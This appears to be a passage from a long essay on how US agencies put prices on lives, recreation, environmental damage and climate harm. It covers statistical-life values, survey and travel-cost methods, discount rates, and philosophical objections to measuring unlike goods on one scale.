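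Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, a book on how governments should regulate risks of death, explains the difference with a formula:

VSLᵢ = (well-being that person i expects to gain by surviving this year) ÷ (well-being that person i gets from one more dollar)

Both parts depend on income. In a simulation based on American data, Adler compared 60-year-olds in the top and bottom fifths of the income scale. He assumed that the richer person has a better life to lose, and so gains about 2.1 times as much well-being from surviving. A dollar also matters about six times as much to the poorer person, who will therefore pay less to reduce the risk of death. Together these differences make the richer person's value 12.6 times as high, and most of the gap comes from how much a dollar matters to each person rather than how much each would lose by dying.

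American agencies avoid this result by using one average for everybody. EPA tells its analysts to apply its figure regardless of age, income or other characteristics. Many people will find this fairer, but it can hurt the poorer people it seems to favour if they have to pay for their own protection. Suppose a drinking-water rule cuts each customer's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 and adds $90 to each bill. At an average value of $10 million per life, the cut is worth $100, so the rule passes. A poor customer whose own value is $4 million would pay only $40 for the cut, so the rule leaves them $50 worse off. If a factory's owners paid for the filters instead, the same customer would gain. A uniform value is therefore easier to defend when someone else bears the cost, though analysts could instead keep individual values and weight them by income.

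### Lives, years and the "senior discount"

Some economists prefer to value years of life rather than lives, because saving a 20-year-old usually adds many more years than saving an 80-year-old. Kearsley starts with a 40-year-old, who can expect to live another 40.7 years. At a discount rate of 3%, those years are equivalent to 23.1 years now, so each is worth $14.1 million ÷ 23.1, or about $611,000. Someone with the equivalent of 10 years left would then count for $6.1 million. At a 7% rate, the value of a year rises to $1.03 million, because the same $14.1 million is spread over fewer discounted years.

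Counting years of life saved assumes that people value each year equally and will pay less for safety as they age. The evidence for this is mixed. Viscusi found that the value of a statistical life rises and then falls over a working life, roughly following income, but is still higher at 65 than at 18.

In 2003, EPA tested how the estimated benefits of Clear Skies, the Bush administration's plan to cut air pollution, would change if deaths among people over 65 counted for 37% less, a figure based on British surveys. If 70% of the deaths avoided were in that age group, the benefits would fall by about 26%. Opponents called the change the "senior death discount", members of Congress joined the protests, and EPA dropped the idea.

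Many economists thought politicians had interfered with rational policymaking, and Banzhaf cites Viscusi as an example. The sociologist Marion Fourcade replied to Viscusi in *The political valuation of life* (2009), arguing, in Banzhaf's summary, that economists are only one voice in a debate about values and resources, and that the public has a right to reject the pricing of lives as demeaning. Viscusi answered that putting a price on health gets it considered. He had begun his career by criticising analyses of dams that favoured construction partly because they left out ecological damage that was hard to price, and he thought lives without a price would be left out in the same way.

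The 1982 dispute supports Viscusi on this point, since the safety agency nearly lost its own rule because it had not put a price on lives. But his answer assumes that the government will decide by adding up benefits and costs, and Fourcade thought the public was entitled to question that. Opponents of the discount could also accept a price of $10 million for a statistical life, as long as it was the same at every age. Viscusi thought that a correct adjustment based on American wages would have left the benefits of Clear Skies almost unchanged.

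Schelling's principle was that people at risk should have a say in what their safety is worth, and in 2003 they seemed to give two answers. Older people said in surveys that they would pay less for their own safety, but the public refused to let the government assign a lower value to older people's deaths. These answers are consistent, because how much people would pay to protect themselves is a different question from how the state should rank its citizens. An analyst who uses only the surveys has chosen to answer the first question rather than the second.

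In guidelines for its economists, EPA (2024) says the ideal value would come from the people a policy affects and fit the type of risk, but that lack of time and resources makes this difficult or impossible. Missing data can't fully explain the use of a single value, since EPA had a figure for older people in 2003 and dropped it after a public outcry, and economists have known for decades that values rise with income. The single value is also a political decision to treat people alike. That decision may well be a good one, but it means the official figure no longer measures what the people affected would pay.

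Agencies can also face pressure to put a higher value on reducing children's risk of death. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission told its analysts to test their results with a doubled value for people under 18. It withdrew the instruction in a notice in the Federal Register (2026), arguing that four surveys, some of them in places such as Milan and Orlando, were too little evidence, and that a person's value does not halve at 18. Robinson, who had co-written the research behind the doubling, had also warned the commission that the ratio was uncertain. The commission feared that it would appear to have inflated benefits to justify the rules it wanted, and that the same reasoning might lead it to neglect older people.

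In 2010 the economist Trudy Ann Cameron proposed "euthanizing" the term "value of a statistical life", which she blamed for much of the trouble because the public hears "value" as intrinsic worth and "lives" as people. She wanted economists to speak of people's "willingness to swap" money for "microrisks". A microrisk is a one-in-a-million chance of death, so $10 million per statistical life becomes $10 per microrisk. EPA proposed a similar change the same year and acknowledged that it would not alter the total benefits of any policy. Clearer words would help readers who think the government has put a price on particular people, but they would not have ended the argument of 2003, because older people would still have counted for $6.30 per microrisk and everyone else for $10.

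### Adler's alternative

Adler thinks the problems with income and age both arise because cost-benefit analysis measures gains in money. He would instead apply a social welfare function to each person's expected lifetime well-being. A utilitarian function adds up these amounts. A prioritarian function gives extra weight to gains for people whose lives are worse overall, including those who would otherwise die young.

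He compared the methods in the simulation, which divides people into 25 groups by age and income. Each policy in the table cuts this year's risk of death by an average of 1 in 100,000 across the population and charges everyone the same amount. The figures show the highest charge per person at which the policy would still pass under each method.

| Who gets the cut in risk | Cost-benefit analysis with individual values | Utilitarian | Prioritarian, moderate priority | Prioritarian, strong priority |
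|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | $96 | $50 | $65 | $94 |
| The youngest | $55 | $72 | $118 | $223 |
| The oldest | $64 | $27 | $24 | $20 |
| The poorest | $23 | $36 | $63 | $118 |
| The richest | $270 | $68 | $66 | $67 |

Cost-benefit analysis based on individual values would let the government charge everyone up to $270 to protect the richest group, but only $23 to protect the poorest. It would also allow a slightly higher charge to protect the oldest than the youngest. Young adults have many more years to lose, but they earn less at that age, so a dollar matters more to them and they are willing to pay less. An agency that used a single average would approve a charge of about $96 to protect any group. That removes the preference for the rich, but it also ignores how much longer the young could expect to live.

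These results depend on Adler's assumptions about how much well-being a given income brings and how bad it is to die. The utilitarian column still favours the richest over the poorest, because the simulation treats a richer life as better to save. Moderate priority for the worse off roughly removes that difference, and strong priority reverses it. Adler favours some priority, but how much to give is a moral choice. Depending on that choice, the acceptable charge for protecting the youngest ranges from $72 to $223.

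## How nature, climate damage and the future are priced

Economists can learn what people pay for safety from wages and car prices. No such market exists for a wild river or a stable climate, and many of the people who will live with a changed climate have not been born. American officials faced the lack of a market in the 1940s, when they had to decide what a day beside a river was worth.

### Echo Park and the price of a visit

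The Bureau of Reclamation first proposed the Echo Park dam before the Second World War, on National Park Service land inside Dinosaur National Monument. The Park Service's director, Newton Drury, supported the dam at first but was fighting it by the late 1940s. The Bureau cared about recreation because visitors' enjoyment raised a dam's benefits and because farmers did not have to repay any cost that officials assigned to recreation.

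In 1948 the Park Service announced that it would stop estimating the value of recreation. It would instead assume that the benefits equalled whatever a project spent on recreation facilities, such as campsites, and assign none of the cost of the dam itself to recreation. The Bureau's leaders were "apoplectic", as Banzhaf puts it, because the rule would lower a project's ratio of benefits to costs and make farmers repay more. If a dam has benefits of $20 million and costs of $10 million, adding $1 million to both lowers the ratio from 2 to 1.91. Under pressure, the Park Service then declared that recreation benefits were twice the costs. This gave every campsite a ratio of 2, however few people used it, and economists across the government rejected the formula. Banzhaf thinks Drury may well have expected them to. Public opinion had meanwhile turned against the dam, and the project had been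 dropped by 1955 without any agreement on what the canyon was worth.

The Park Service had also asked ten experts how to value its parks. Nine said it could not be done. The tenth, the economist Harold Hotelling, pointed out that the time and money visitors spend getting to a free park are a price. People who live further away spend more and come less often, so an economist can use distance as Dupuit used the toll on his footbridge.

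Suppose three towns of equal size lie at different distances from a park, and their residents have similar incomes and tastes:

| Town | Cost of a trip | Trips a year | Total spent on trips | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | $10 | 6,000 | $60,000 | $90,000 |
| Middle | $20 | 4,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| Far | $30 | 2,000 | $60,000 | $10,000 |

Each extra $10 of cost reduces the number of trips by 2,000, so nobody would come at $40. The most eager visitor from the near town would pay almost $40 for a trip that costs $10, and so gains almost $30, while the least eager gains almost nothing. The average gain is $15, which comes to $90,000 over 6,000 trips. Adding the gains from the other two towns brings the park's total surplus to $140,000 a year.

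The Park Service ignored Hotelling's proposal and followed its own economist, who wanted an objective measure. It began collecting figures on what visitors spent each day and officially adopted this measure in 1957. But spending is a poor guide to enjoyment. The middle town spends more on its trips than the near town but gains less than half as much from them.

Spending also fails to measure what the country gains. *The Three-Ring Circus* describes a hearing on another proposed dam, at Bridge Canyon, where a witness called Larson defended recreation benefits of about $1.5 million a year by listing the petrol, tyres and lodging that tourists would buy. A congressman named Engle replied that without the dam they would take their holidays somewhere else and buy the same things there.

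Hotelling's method caught on slowly. According to *Consumer Surplus with Apology* (2023), a chapter in Banzhaf's history of environmental economics, many economists thought consumers' surplus was an outdated idea with little connection to reality, until Marion Clawson and Jack Knetsch found ways to apply it. It is now a standard tool. Earle (2025), in *Valuing America's Best Idea*, used telephone surveys and visitor counts to estimate the surplus from 140 national parks, which peaked at $12 billion a year, almost five times the Park Service's operating budget in 2019. The Park Service publishes an annual report on visitor spending but has no regular estimate of what visitors gain.

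The method depends on assumptions that are hard to check. An analyst has to put a dollar value on an hour of driving, even though the driver may enjoy it. Keen hikers may have moved to the near town because of the park, so the far town's residents would visit less often than the near town's even if the trip cost them only $10. Many trips also have several purposes. Earle excluded the visits that were not the main reason for a trip, about 46% of the total, and so probably underestimated the surplus.

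The results also favour parks near cities. Earle estimates that Gateway National Recreation Area, beside New York, produces $492 million of surplus a year and the Grand Canyon $333 million. These figures are a sensible measure of where people get the most recreation, but they are little help in judging which place it would be worse to lose. They are based on trips, so they leave out people who never visit the Grand Canyon but may still care that it exists.

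### Asking people what they would pay

Economists have to measure that concern by asking people about it. In a contingent valuation survey, interviewers describe a change, such as the protection of a forest, and ask people what they would pay for it. Earle cites a survey in which respondents considered paying higher income taxes to prevent cuts to the parks. It implied a value of $92 billion a year for the whole park system and its programmes. This figure is higher than Earle's $12 billion partly because it covers more parks, but it also includes the value that people place on parks they don't visit.

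Surveys of this kind became a matter of corporate liability after March 1989, when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Few Americans would ever visit the damaged coast. The state of Alaska hired a team led by the economist Richard Carson, which asked households across the country whether they would pay a one-off tax for a programme to prevent another such spill. The median answer was $31, or $2.8 billion across about 91 million households. By then Exxon had settled the governments' civil claims for $900 million, but other companies could expect similar surveys after future spills.

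Exxon paid economists to examine the method. Their most damaging result came from a study in which William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop birds dying in ponds of waste oil. One group heard that the measure would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Across a million households, the first group's average works out to $40,000 per bird and the last group's to $440. Critics concluded that people were expressing general approval of a good cause, and that nobody should multiply such answers by the number of households in the country.

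Carson and other defenders blamed the wording of the questions. The interviewers had also described the birds as a share of the total population, which was below 1% in the first two cases and about 2% in the third, so respondents may have thought all three losses were small. Carson later listed more than thirty studies in which people offered more when they would get more. But it is harder to show that answers rise by the right amount, because nobody has an independent figure for what a bird is worth to people who will never see it.

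The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which was writing rules for claims after oil spills, asked a panel led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to judge the method. In 1993 the panel concluded that a careful survey could give courts a starting point for setting damages, but it imposed strict conditions. Researchers should interview people in person and ask them to vote for or against a programme at a stated cost, as in a referendum. They should describe the damage accurately, and remind people of similar places that remained unharmed and of other uses for their money. They should also show that people's answers varied with the scale of the damage, unlike those in the bird survey.

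These conditions make surveys more consistent and harder to manipulate, but the basic weakness remains that respondents don't have to pay. An article in the economics magazine Choices gives this as a reason many economists trust the travel cost method more. But for people who value a place without visiting it, the only alternative to a survey is to leave their concern out of the total.

### Buying a valley or selling it

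The panel also told researchers to ask about willingness to pay rather than willingness to accept. It considered this the conservative choice because people ask for much more to give something up than they would offer to obtain it. In 1974, Judd Hammack and Gardner Brown found that duck hunters would pay an average of $247 to keep a season's hunting but wanted $1,044 to give it up. John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 studies in 2002 and found that people asked, on average, for about seven times what they would pay. They asked for about three times as much for ordinary goods and about ten times as much for public goods such as clean air.

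Limited income explains part of the gap between what people would pay to keep something and what they would accept to give it up, but the lack of a substitute explains more. Someone who loses a common coffee mug can use the money to buy another, so the two prices should be close, but no amount of money can replace Echo Park. Psychologists add that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. In experiments, the gap appears even with mugs, where neither income nor scarcity can explain it.

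A recommendation can depend on whether analysts count what people would pay to keep something or what they would want in compensation for losing it. Suppose a dam would bring a net gain of $1 million before counting the loss of the valley it would flood. Each of 10,000 local people would pay $50 to keep the valley and would want $200 to accept its loss. If the builders have the right to flood the valley, the residents would have to pay them not to, and could raise only $500,000, so the dam passes by $500,000. If the residents have a right to the valley, the builders would have to pay them $2 million, and the dam fails by $1 million.

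The analyst has changed only the assumption about who owns the valley, and no survey can reveal who ought to own it. After an oil spill the law settles this, because the company has damaged something that belonged to the public. The public is therefore a seller, but the panel treated it as a buyer of its own coast. The panel had practical reasons, since people asked to name a price for a coastline may refuse or give an enormous figure. But Knetsch, who had helped to develop the travel cost method, argued for decades that analysts who use willingness to pay for losses will routinely understate them and allow too much damage.

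### One more tonne of carbon dioxide

Climate change spreads the same difficulties over the whole world and several centuries. The social cost of carbon is the money value of the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Economists calculate it with computer models that link four steps:

1. They forecast population, economic growth and emissions, then add a small extra amount of carbon dioxide in one year.
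2. A climate model estimates how much warmer the extra gas makes each later year.
3. Damage functions turn the warming into money. They cover effects such as lower harvests, property lost to storms and the cost of air conditioning, and newer models include deaths from heat.
4. The economists discount each year's extra damage to the present and add it up.

For one extra tonne, the last step is

SCC = Σ ΔDₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ, summed over all the years in the model

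Here ΔDₜ is the extra damage in year t and r is the discount rate. An agency multiplies the result by the tonnes a rule would prevent. A rule that prevents 10 million tonnes has climate benefits of $1.9 billion if the social cost of carbon is $190 a tonne, and $10 million if it is $1.

American governments have used figures almost that far apart. EPA began to price carbon dioxide after a federal court objected in 2008 to a fuel-economy rule that gave it no value. The Obama administration set up an interagency working group to produce one estimate for all agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) gives the later figures, most of them for a tonne emitted in 2030:

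| Year and administration | Value per tonne | Discount rate | Damage counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, Obama | $50 (2007 dollars) | 2.5% | Worldwide |
| 2019, Trump | $1 to $8 (2016 dollars) | 7% to 3% | United States |
| 2021, Biden | $89 (2020 dollars) | 2.5% | Worldwide |
| 2023, Biden | $140 to $380 (2020 dollars) | 2.5% to 1.5% | Worldwide |
| Since May 2025, Trump | No official value | None set | United States |

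The best-known figure from 2023, $190, is for a tonne emitted in 2020, at a rate of 2%.

Some of these changes came from research. In 2017 the National Academies recommended a new way of modelling each step, and EPA followed much of that advice in 2023. At a discount rate of 2.5%, the new methods raised the value of a tonne from $89 to $140. Lowering the rate to 1.5% then raised the value to $380, a bigger increase than years of new climate science and economics had produced. The 2019 figures are just as sensitive to the rate, which alone accounts for the difference between $1 and $8. They were also low because EPA left out damage abroad.

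President Trump disbanded the working group on 20 January 2025 and withdrew its estimates. Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of OIRA, then told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025) that the occasions for pricing greenhouse gases would be "few to none". He instructed them to consider emissions only as far as a statute plainly requires, and not to put a money value on them even where a court makes them count the tonnes. He argued that the uncertainties were too great and that a dollar figure would mislead the public. The uncertainties he listed included future growth, population, technology, the right discount rate and whether human emissions are changing the climate at all.

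Scientists settled the last of these questions long ago. The others are legitimate, and the range from $1 to $380 supports Clark's complaint that the figure depends heavily on who calculates it. But an agency that leaves the damage out of its total gets the same net benefit as one that values it at zero, and zero is below every estimate in the table. Michael Greenstone, an economist who helped create the official figure, told the reporter Lisa Friedman that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy.

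Clark's argument resembles the one the Park Service made in 1948, that nobody could measure the value of its canyons. But the Park Service was resisting a dam, while Clark was making it easier to approve oil wells and power stations. Refusing to price nature protects it only if officials have some other reason to consider it.

The federal government still had no official figure for the social cost of carbon in late 2026. When EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles that year, it left out climate damage, arguing that the effect on temperature was smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* replies that the small effects of many policies add up. Some states still use the social cost of carbon, and Pope (2026), in *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?*, reported in October that it appeared in the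 Virginia governor's new energy plan.

### What a dollar of harm in a century is worth today

A discount rate that hardly matters for next year's repairs can decide everything about the next century. At 2%, $1,000 of damage in 100 years counts as about $138 today. At 3% it counts as $52, and at 7% as $1. (All these rates exclude inflation.)

One justification for discounting is that money can earn a return. If a government spends $100 now to prevent $1,000 of damage in a century, it gives up the chance to invest the $100. At 3% the investment would grow to about $1,920, enough for people then to repair the damage and have about $920 left. At 2% it would grow to only $724, so preventing the damage would be better.

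This is the compensation test again, with descendants as the losers. They would be better off with the investment only if somebody made it, left it alone for a hundred years and gave them the proceeds. No government has set up such a fund for the victims of climate change. The argument also assumes that money can repair the damage, but while it can pay for a new sea wall, it can't bring back an extinct species.

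The other justification concerns how much good a dollar does at different times. Economists usually express it with a formula named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

The first term, δ, is pure time preference, the rate at which the analyst marks down people's well-being just because it comes later. The term g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Someone twice as rich gets half as much benefit from another dollar if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

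If δ is zero, η is 1 and consumption growth, g, is 2% a year, the discount rate is 2%. After a century people will be about 7.2 times as rich, so each dollar will do them a bit less than a seventh as much good, which is why $1,000 of their losses counts as $138. If climate change or anything else stopped growth, g and the discount rate would both be zero. Some people's incomes also don't grow even when the average does, and many of the worst losses may fall on them.

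Two economists who accepted this formula reached very different conclusions about climate policy. In a 2006 review for the British government, Nicholas Stern set δ at 0.1%, to allow only for the chance that humanity would not survive. With η at 1 and growth of 1.3%, the discount rate was 1.4%, and Stern called for large, immediate cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus of Yale used 1.5% for δ, 2 for η and growth of about 2%, which gives a rate of 5.5%, and recommended a slower start. At Stern's rate, $1,000 of damage a century from now is worth $249 today, while at Nordhaus's it is worth less than $5.

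Stern thought it wrong to count people for less because of their date of birth, and Ramsey himself had called the practice "ethically indefensible". Nordhaus wanted a rate that matched the returns people actually earn and accept. He thought a rate chosen on ethical grounds would make governments choose climate projects with lower returns than schools or factories. Outsiders can check his approach more easily because it uses market data, which also makes it look more objective. But a bond market shows how living savers trade their own present against their own future, so using it to decide how much later generations matter is a value judgment, just as choosing δ directly is.

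Even an economist who wants to follow the market can't observe the return on capital a century from now. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. At 1%, $1,000 of damage in 100 years is worth $370 today, and at 7% it is worth $1. The average is about $185, which corresponds to a single rate of 1.7%, well below the 4% average of the two rates. Over long periods, the low rate accounts for almost all of the average value because damage discounted at the high rate is worth almost nothing today. This argument for using lower rates for more distant years doesn't depend on anyone's view of future generations. The National Academies told the government in 2017 that its 2003 guidance had not dealt adequately with such uncertainty.

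### From 3% and 7% to 2% and back

The official American discount rates rest on two justifications. The first is that a government that draws money away from private investment gives up the return it would have earned. White House budget officials adopted 7% in 1992 as an estimate of that return before tax, replacing an earlier rate of 10%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Projects*. The second is that when a rule mainly reduces what households consume, the appropriate rate is the lower one at which they are willing to postpone spending. In the 2003 Circular A-4, budget officials set this lower rate at 3%, based on returns from government bonds, and told agencies to show results at both rates. The Corps of Engineers' statutory rate for planning dams was 3.125% in 2016, less than half the rate that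 White House staff applied to the same dams in the budget.

The Biden administration's 2% discount rate came from almost the same calculation as the old 3%, with newer data. According to a defence of the change on the American Economic Association's website, one common measure of the bond return had been below 3% in every quarter since 2003. The administration also promised to update the rate every three years, the law firm Bergeson & Campbell reported. Someone who had accepted the reasoning of 2003 had little reason to object to the new number, though they could object to dropping the 7% rate. One of the government's own peer reviewers recalls in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* that most of the reviewers thought the changes on discounting ill-advised.

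The return of the 2003 circular in 2025 restored the 3% and 7% discount rates, and OIRA uses only the 7% rate for its running total of regulatory costs and savings. By the method in OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, a yearly cost of $200 million counts as $187 million if it starts in 2025 and $163 million if it starts in 2027. A two-year delay makes little difference at either rate, but a delay of a century makes a large one. If a statute does oblige an agency to price climate damage, Clark's guidance requires it to follow the 2003 circular, whose 3% and 7% rates value $1,000 of harm in 2126 at $52 and $1 respectively.

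## Whether unlike goods can be measured on one scale

Once an agency has a dollar figure for a death, a day beside a river and the damage from a storm in 2126, it can add them up. Some critics object to adding them at all, however sound the figures are, because they think certain goods differ too much from one another, or from money, to belong in one total.

### Four claims that sound alike

People who say "you can't put a price on that" may mean quite different things. Suppose a new road would save commuters time but destroy an old burial ground. An opponent could be making any of these claims:

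| Claim | What the opponent might say | What would follow for cost-benefit analysis |
|---|---|---|
| No common scale | "Nobody can say how many hours of driving the graves are worth." | The total doesn't measure how good each option is, though it may be a rough guide |
| No ranking | "Neither option is better, and they aren't equally good either." | Any total that favours one option is wrong |
| Wrong to price | "Keeping the graves is better, and asking what they would fetch is an insult." | The result may be right, but the agency should reach it another way |
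| Protected by a right | "The families have a right to the graves, whatever the commuters would gain." | The total may be right, but it doesn't decide the matter |

In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a 1997 collection, the philosopher Ruth Chang calls two things "incommensurable" if no scale of units can measure both precisely, and "incomparable" if nobody can truly say how one compares with the other. The ancient Greeks, who knew only whole numbers and their ratios, could not measure the side and the diagonal of a square in the same unit, but they could see that the diagonal was longer. Similarly, someone can know that keeping the graves is better without knowing by how many dollars.

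In 1997 Chang thought cost-benefit analysis could probably survive the lack of a common scale, because precise measurement did not seem essential to it. In a later handbook chapter, *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, she wrote that the lack of a scale undermines the method and leaves it at best a "crude heuristic" for rational choice. Whether the method needs a common scale depends on how an agency uses it. An official needs common units to subtract $10 million of costs from $13.4 million of benefits, but not to list the pros and cons and judge which matter more.

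Matthew Adler and Eric Posner could accept the description of cost-benefit analysis as a "crude heuristic", since they defend it only as a rough guide to well-being. Their defense faces a more serious threat if two options can't be ranked. When neither option is better and they aren't equally good, a rough guide has no correct answer to approximate.

Incommensurable values may not often prevent two options from being ranked. In *Problems of Incommensurability*, Boot argues that the ranking can still be clear. For example, a society with much more liberty than another and only slightly less equality is better, other things being equal. Boot thinks the ranking fails only when neither value is definitely more important and each option is significantly ahead on one of them.

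A right limits where cost-benefit analysis applies, but it does not show that the method is mistaken. In the 1981 cotton dust case, the Supreme Court asked what Congress had promised textile workers, so a more accurate estimate of costs and benefits would not have changed its answer.

### A marsh and a clinic

Philosophers who think some options have no ranking usually start from a puzzle about small improvements. Suppose a county can afford either to restore a marsh or to open a clinic in a poor district. Its officials have studied both projects and don't think either is better. A contractor then offers to restore the marsh for $1,000 less. The cheaper restoration is clearly better than the original one, but few people would say it is better than the clinic.

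If they are right, the marsh and the clinic were never equally good. Two equally good options must compare in the same way with everything else:

if marsh = clinic, and cheaper marsh > marsh, then cheaper marsh > clinic

The officials reject that conclusion, so they must also deny that the two projects were equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) traces versions of this argument to the 1950s. The argument's best-known example comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who in 1986 imagined someone choosing between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist.

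No cost-benefit analysis can produce the officials' answer. If each project has a net benefit of $3 million, the cheaper marsh has a net benefit of $3.001 million and ranks higher. Using a unit other than dollars wouldn't help, because any method that gives each option a single number will rank one above the other or rank them equal.

Raz concluded that such options are incomparable, which he called "incommensurable". Reason favours neither, so a person can choose either without making a mistake. That may be acceptable for someone choosing a career, but a government has to justify its choices to the people who lose by them. Boot gives the example of a hospital that can treat only 500 of 1,000 patients. Treatment would give the 500 who are seriously ill the equivalent of one year each in full health, and the 500 who are less ill two years each. To maximise health, the hospital would treat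 the less ill, for a gain of 1,000 years instead of 500. Boot thinks no impartial reason determines how much extra benefit it takes to outweigh greater need, so the hospital can't fully justify its choice to the patients it turns away.

Chang thinks Raz was too quick to call such goods incomparable. He assumed that if two things are comparable, one must be better or they must be equal. She proposes that they can also be "on a par". Her argument, applied to the county, starts with a clinic that treats one sprained ankle a year, which is clearly worse than the marsh. The clinic then improves in small steps, each adding one patient, until it is a good clinic. Chang thinks so small a change, in one respect only, can't make two comparable things incomparable. So the marsh must still be comparable with the good clinic, even though neither is better and they aren't equal.

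Arguments of this form can go wrong. Losing one hair never seems to make a man bald, but a man who loses enough hairs is bald. The philosopher John Broome thinks "better than" is vague in the way "bald" is, so that for some pairs of options it is neither true nor false that one is better. Others think that one option is better in such cases, but people can't tell which.

These disagreements affect what the county can tell its residents. It can say that it compared the two projects and found the clinic no worse than the marsh if they are on a par, but not if they are incomparable. In either case, if the puzzle is due to more than ignorance, a $1,000 difference in net benefit is no reason to prefer the marsh. It is much less clear how large the difference would have to be, and neither Raz's account nor Chang's provides a figure.

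### Consumers and citizens

Other critics attack the use of willingness to pay as evidence of value. The philosopher Mark Sagoff's 1981 article *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima* describes a conference in Lewiston, New York, where the federal government had buried radioactive waste from the wartime atomic bomb project. Parents had learned of leukaemia among local children. One speaker suggested that if the parents knew the facts and could decide in a free market, they would choose to live near the site. The parents wanted to know how great the danger was and whether anyone had the right to impose it on them, and they didn't see what their willingness to pay had to do with either question.

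Sagoff distinguishes what people want for themselves as consumers from what they judge, as citizens, to be right for the community. He admits that he once saved $50 by getting out of some traffic tickets through a corrupt judge, then helped vote the judge out. He also bought drinks in throwaway bottles and urged his state senator to ban the bottles. An analyst who studied his shopping would conclude that he valued convenience more than clean roadsides, and would miss what he thought the law should be.

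Analysts can try to include such judgments by treating them as wants. Sagoff cites economists who estimated the willingness to pay of Vietnam War protesters. In his view, this confuses an opinion with a desire. He argues that whether the war was justified depended on the reasons for and against it, and that money couldn't change the answer, just as it couldn't make three the square root of six. He adds that economists argue for their own belief that policy should be efficient rather than offering to pay for it, and he asks why everyone else's beliefs should be measured by what they would pay.

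This is a strong objection to counting moral opinions as consumer wants. A resident who says that dumping waste in Lewiston is unjust isn't reporting a personal loss that money could make up for. But citizens still have to consider what they would give up by acting on their principles, and Sagoff agrees. He accepts cost-effectiveness analysis, and he thinks it would be foolish to base policy only on the hope of a "natural" and "safe" world.

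Sagoff's examples also allow a less flattering explanation. Returning bottles takes effort every week, while supporting a ban has almost no consequences for a voter, since one vote rarely decides anything. People who support the ban but don't return their bottles may be expressing a considered judgment, or they may approve only because it is easy. Economists had the same doubt about surveys that asked people what they would pay to save birds. Sagoff would leave the decision to a legislature, which can debate the reasons in public but would still have to decide how much to spend on safety.

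### What it means to say "not for sale"

Steven Kelman of Harvard objected to pricing even where people know what they would pay. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis: An Ethical Critique* (1981), he compared pricing to a thermometer that changes the temperature of the liquid it measures. He argued that people who declare something not for sale show that they value it for its own sake, and avoid having to reconsider that judgment with every offer. He thought that if people had to keep saying how much they would take for their vote, they would soon value it less.

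Kelman supports this prediction about behaviour mainly with comparisons, such as the low value of praise that someone has paid for. A figure in the appendix of a regulatory analysis may not have the same effect as an offer to buy a vote. Refusing to price something can also backfire, as it nearly did for the worker-safety agency in 1982.

Kelman also argued that some acts are right even when their costs exceed their benefits. He imagined an explorer who promises a dying friend to return to the Arctic in ten years and light a candle. Keeping the promise would be a great nuisance, and breaking it would harm no one because nobody else knows of it, but many people think the explorer should go. Kelman believed workers and people with asthma have claims of this kind on the rest of society. He didn't think such claims were absolute, so officials would have to deliberate when the claims conflicted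 with each other or with the general welfare.

In *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a set of replies to Kelman, the lawyer James DeLong answered that talking about rights obscures questions of how much. Cleaning a city's air might keep one asthmatic from having to leave and put 1,000 people out of work, or it might help 1,000 asthmatics and eliminate one job. An official who asks only whether clean air matters more than employment will treat these cases alike. In the same collection, the economist Robert Solow objected that textbooks on the method already accept that an ethical principle can override its results. That answers Kelman's point about rights if officials follow the textbooks. But the order President Reagan issued that February made an exception only for legal requirements, not for ethical principles.

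The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that prices do not suit everything, because people value things in different ways. They love their children, respect strangers, admire paintings and use tools. A price suits things that people value for their use, because one useful thing can replace another. In her view, someone who puts a price on a friend, whatever the amount, treats the friend as a tool. Anderson also doubted that wages for dangerous work show what workers think their lives are worth, since a miner who takes a risky job to feed a family may be meeting an obligation to them.

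Anderson thought people can choose rationally without comparing how valuable their options are. They can instead follow the norms that suit each good, as parents do when they look after a sick child without first working out how valuable other uses of the evening would be. Raz similarly thought that only people who refuse to compare friends with money can have friends, and he concluded that friendship and money are incomparable.

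Chang objects that if Raz were right, keeping a friend would be no better than selling the friend for a dollar. It plainly is better, so the refusal to sell is evidence that friendship ranks far above money. She also thinks critics like Anderson often fail to say in what respect two things can't be compared. Cheese is better than chalk as a housewarming present, but "better" means nothing unless a respect is stated or understood. When someone says that the merits of a samurai's code of honour and the Protestant work ethic can't be compared, there may be no respect in which they could compete. Where options do compete, Chang thinks a justified choice needs a comparison. A judge who gives a pianist first prize must be able to tell the loser how the two compared in musical talent.

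Anderson has an answer for public decisions. A piano competition has a settled purpose, but a dispute over a burial ground is partly about what purpose the decision should serve. An agency that compares the graves with the road by their effects on welfare has already decided to treat the graves as a source of welfare. Chang's argument also supports cost-benefit analysis less than it may seem to, because she shows that people can often rank unlike things, and ranking them doesn't require a price.

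### Whether every choice implies a price

Defenders of pricing answer all these critics by arguing that governments can't avoid choosing between safety and money, and that every choice implies a price whether or not anyone states it. In Kelman's own example, a regulator who approves a rule that costs $1 billion and saves 100 lives has in effect valued each life at $10 million or more. Defenders think it would be better to state that value openly.

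But a single choice shows only a limit. If v is the value of preventing a death, approving that rule implies

v ≥ $1 billion ÷ 100 = $10 million

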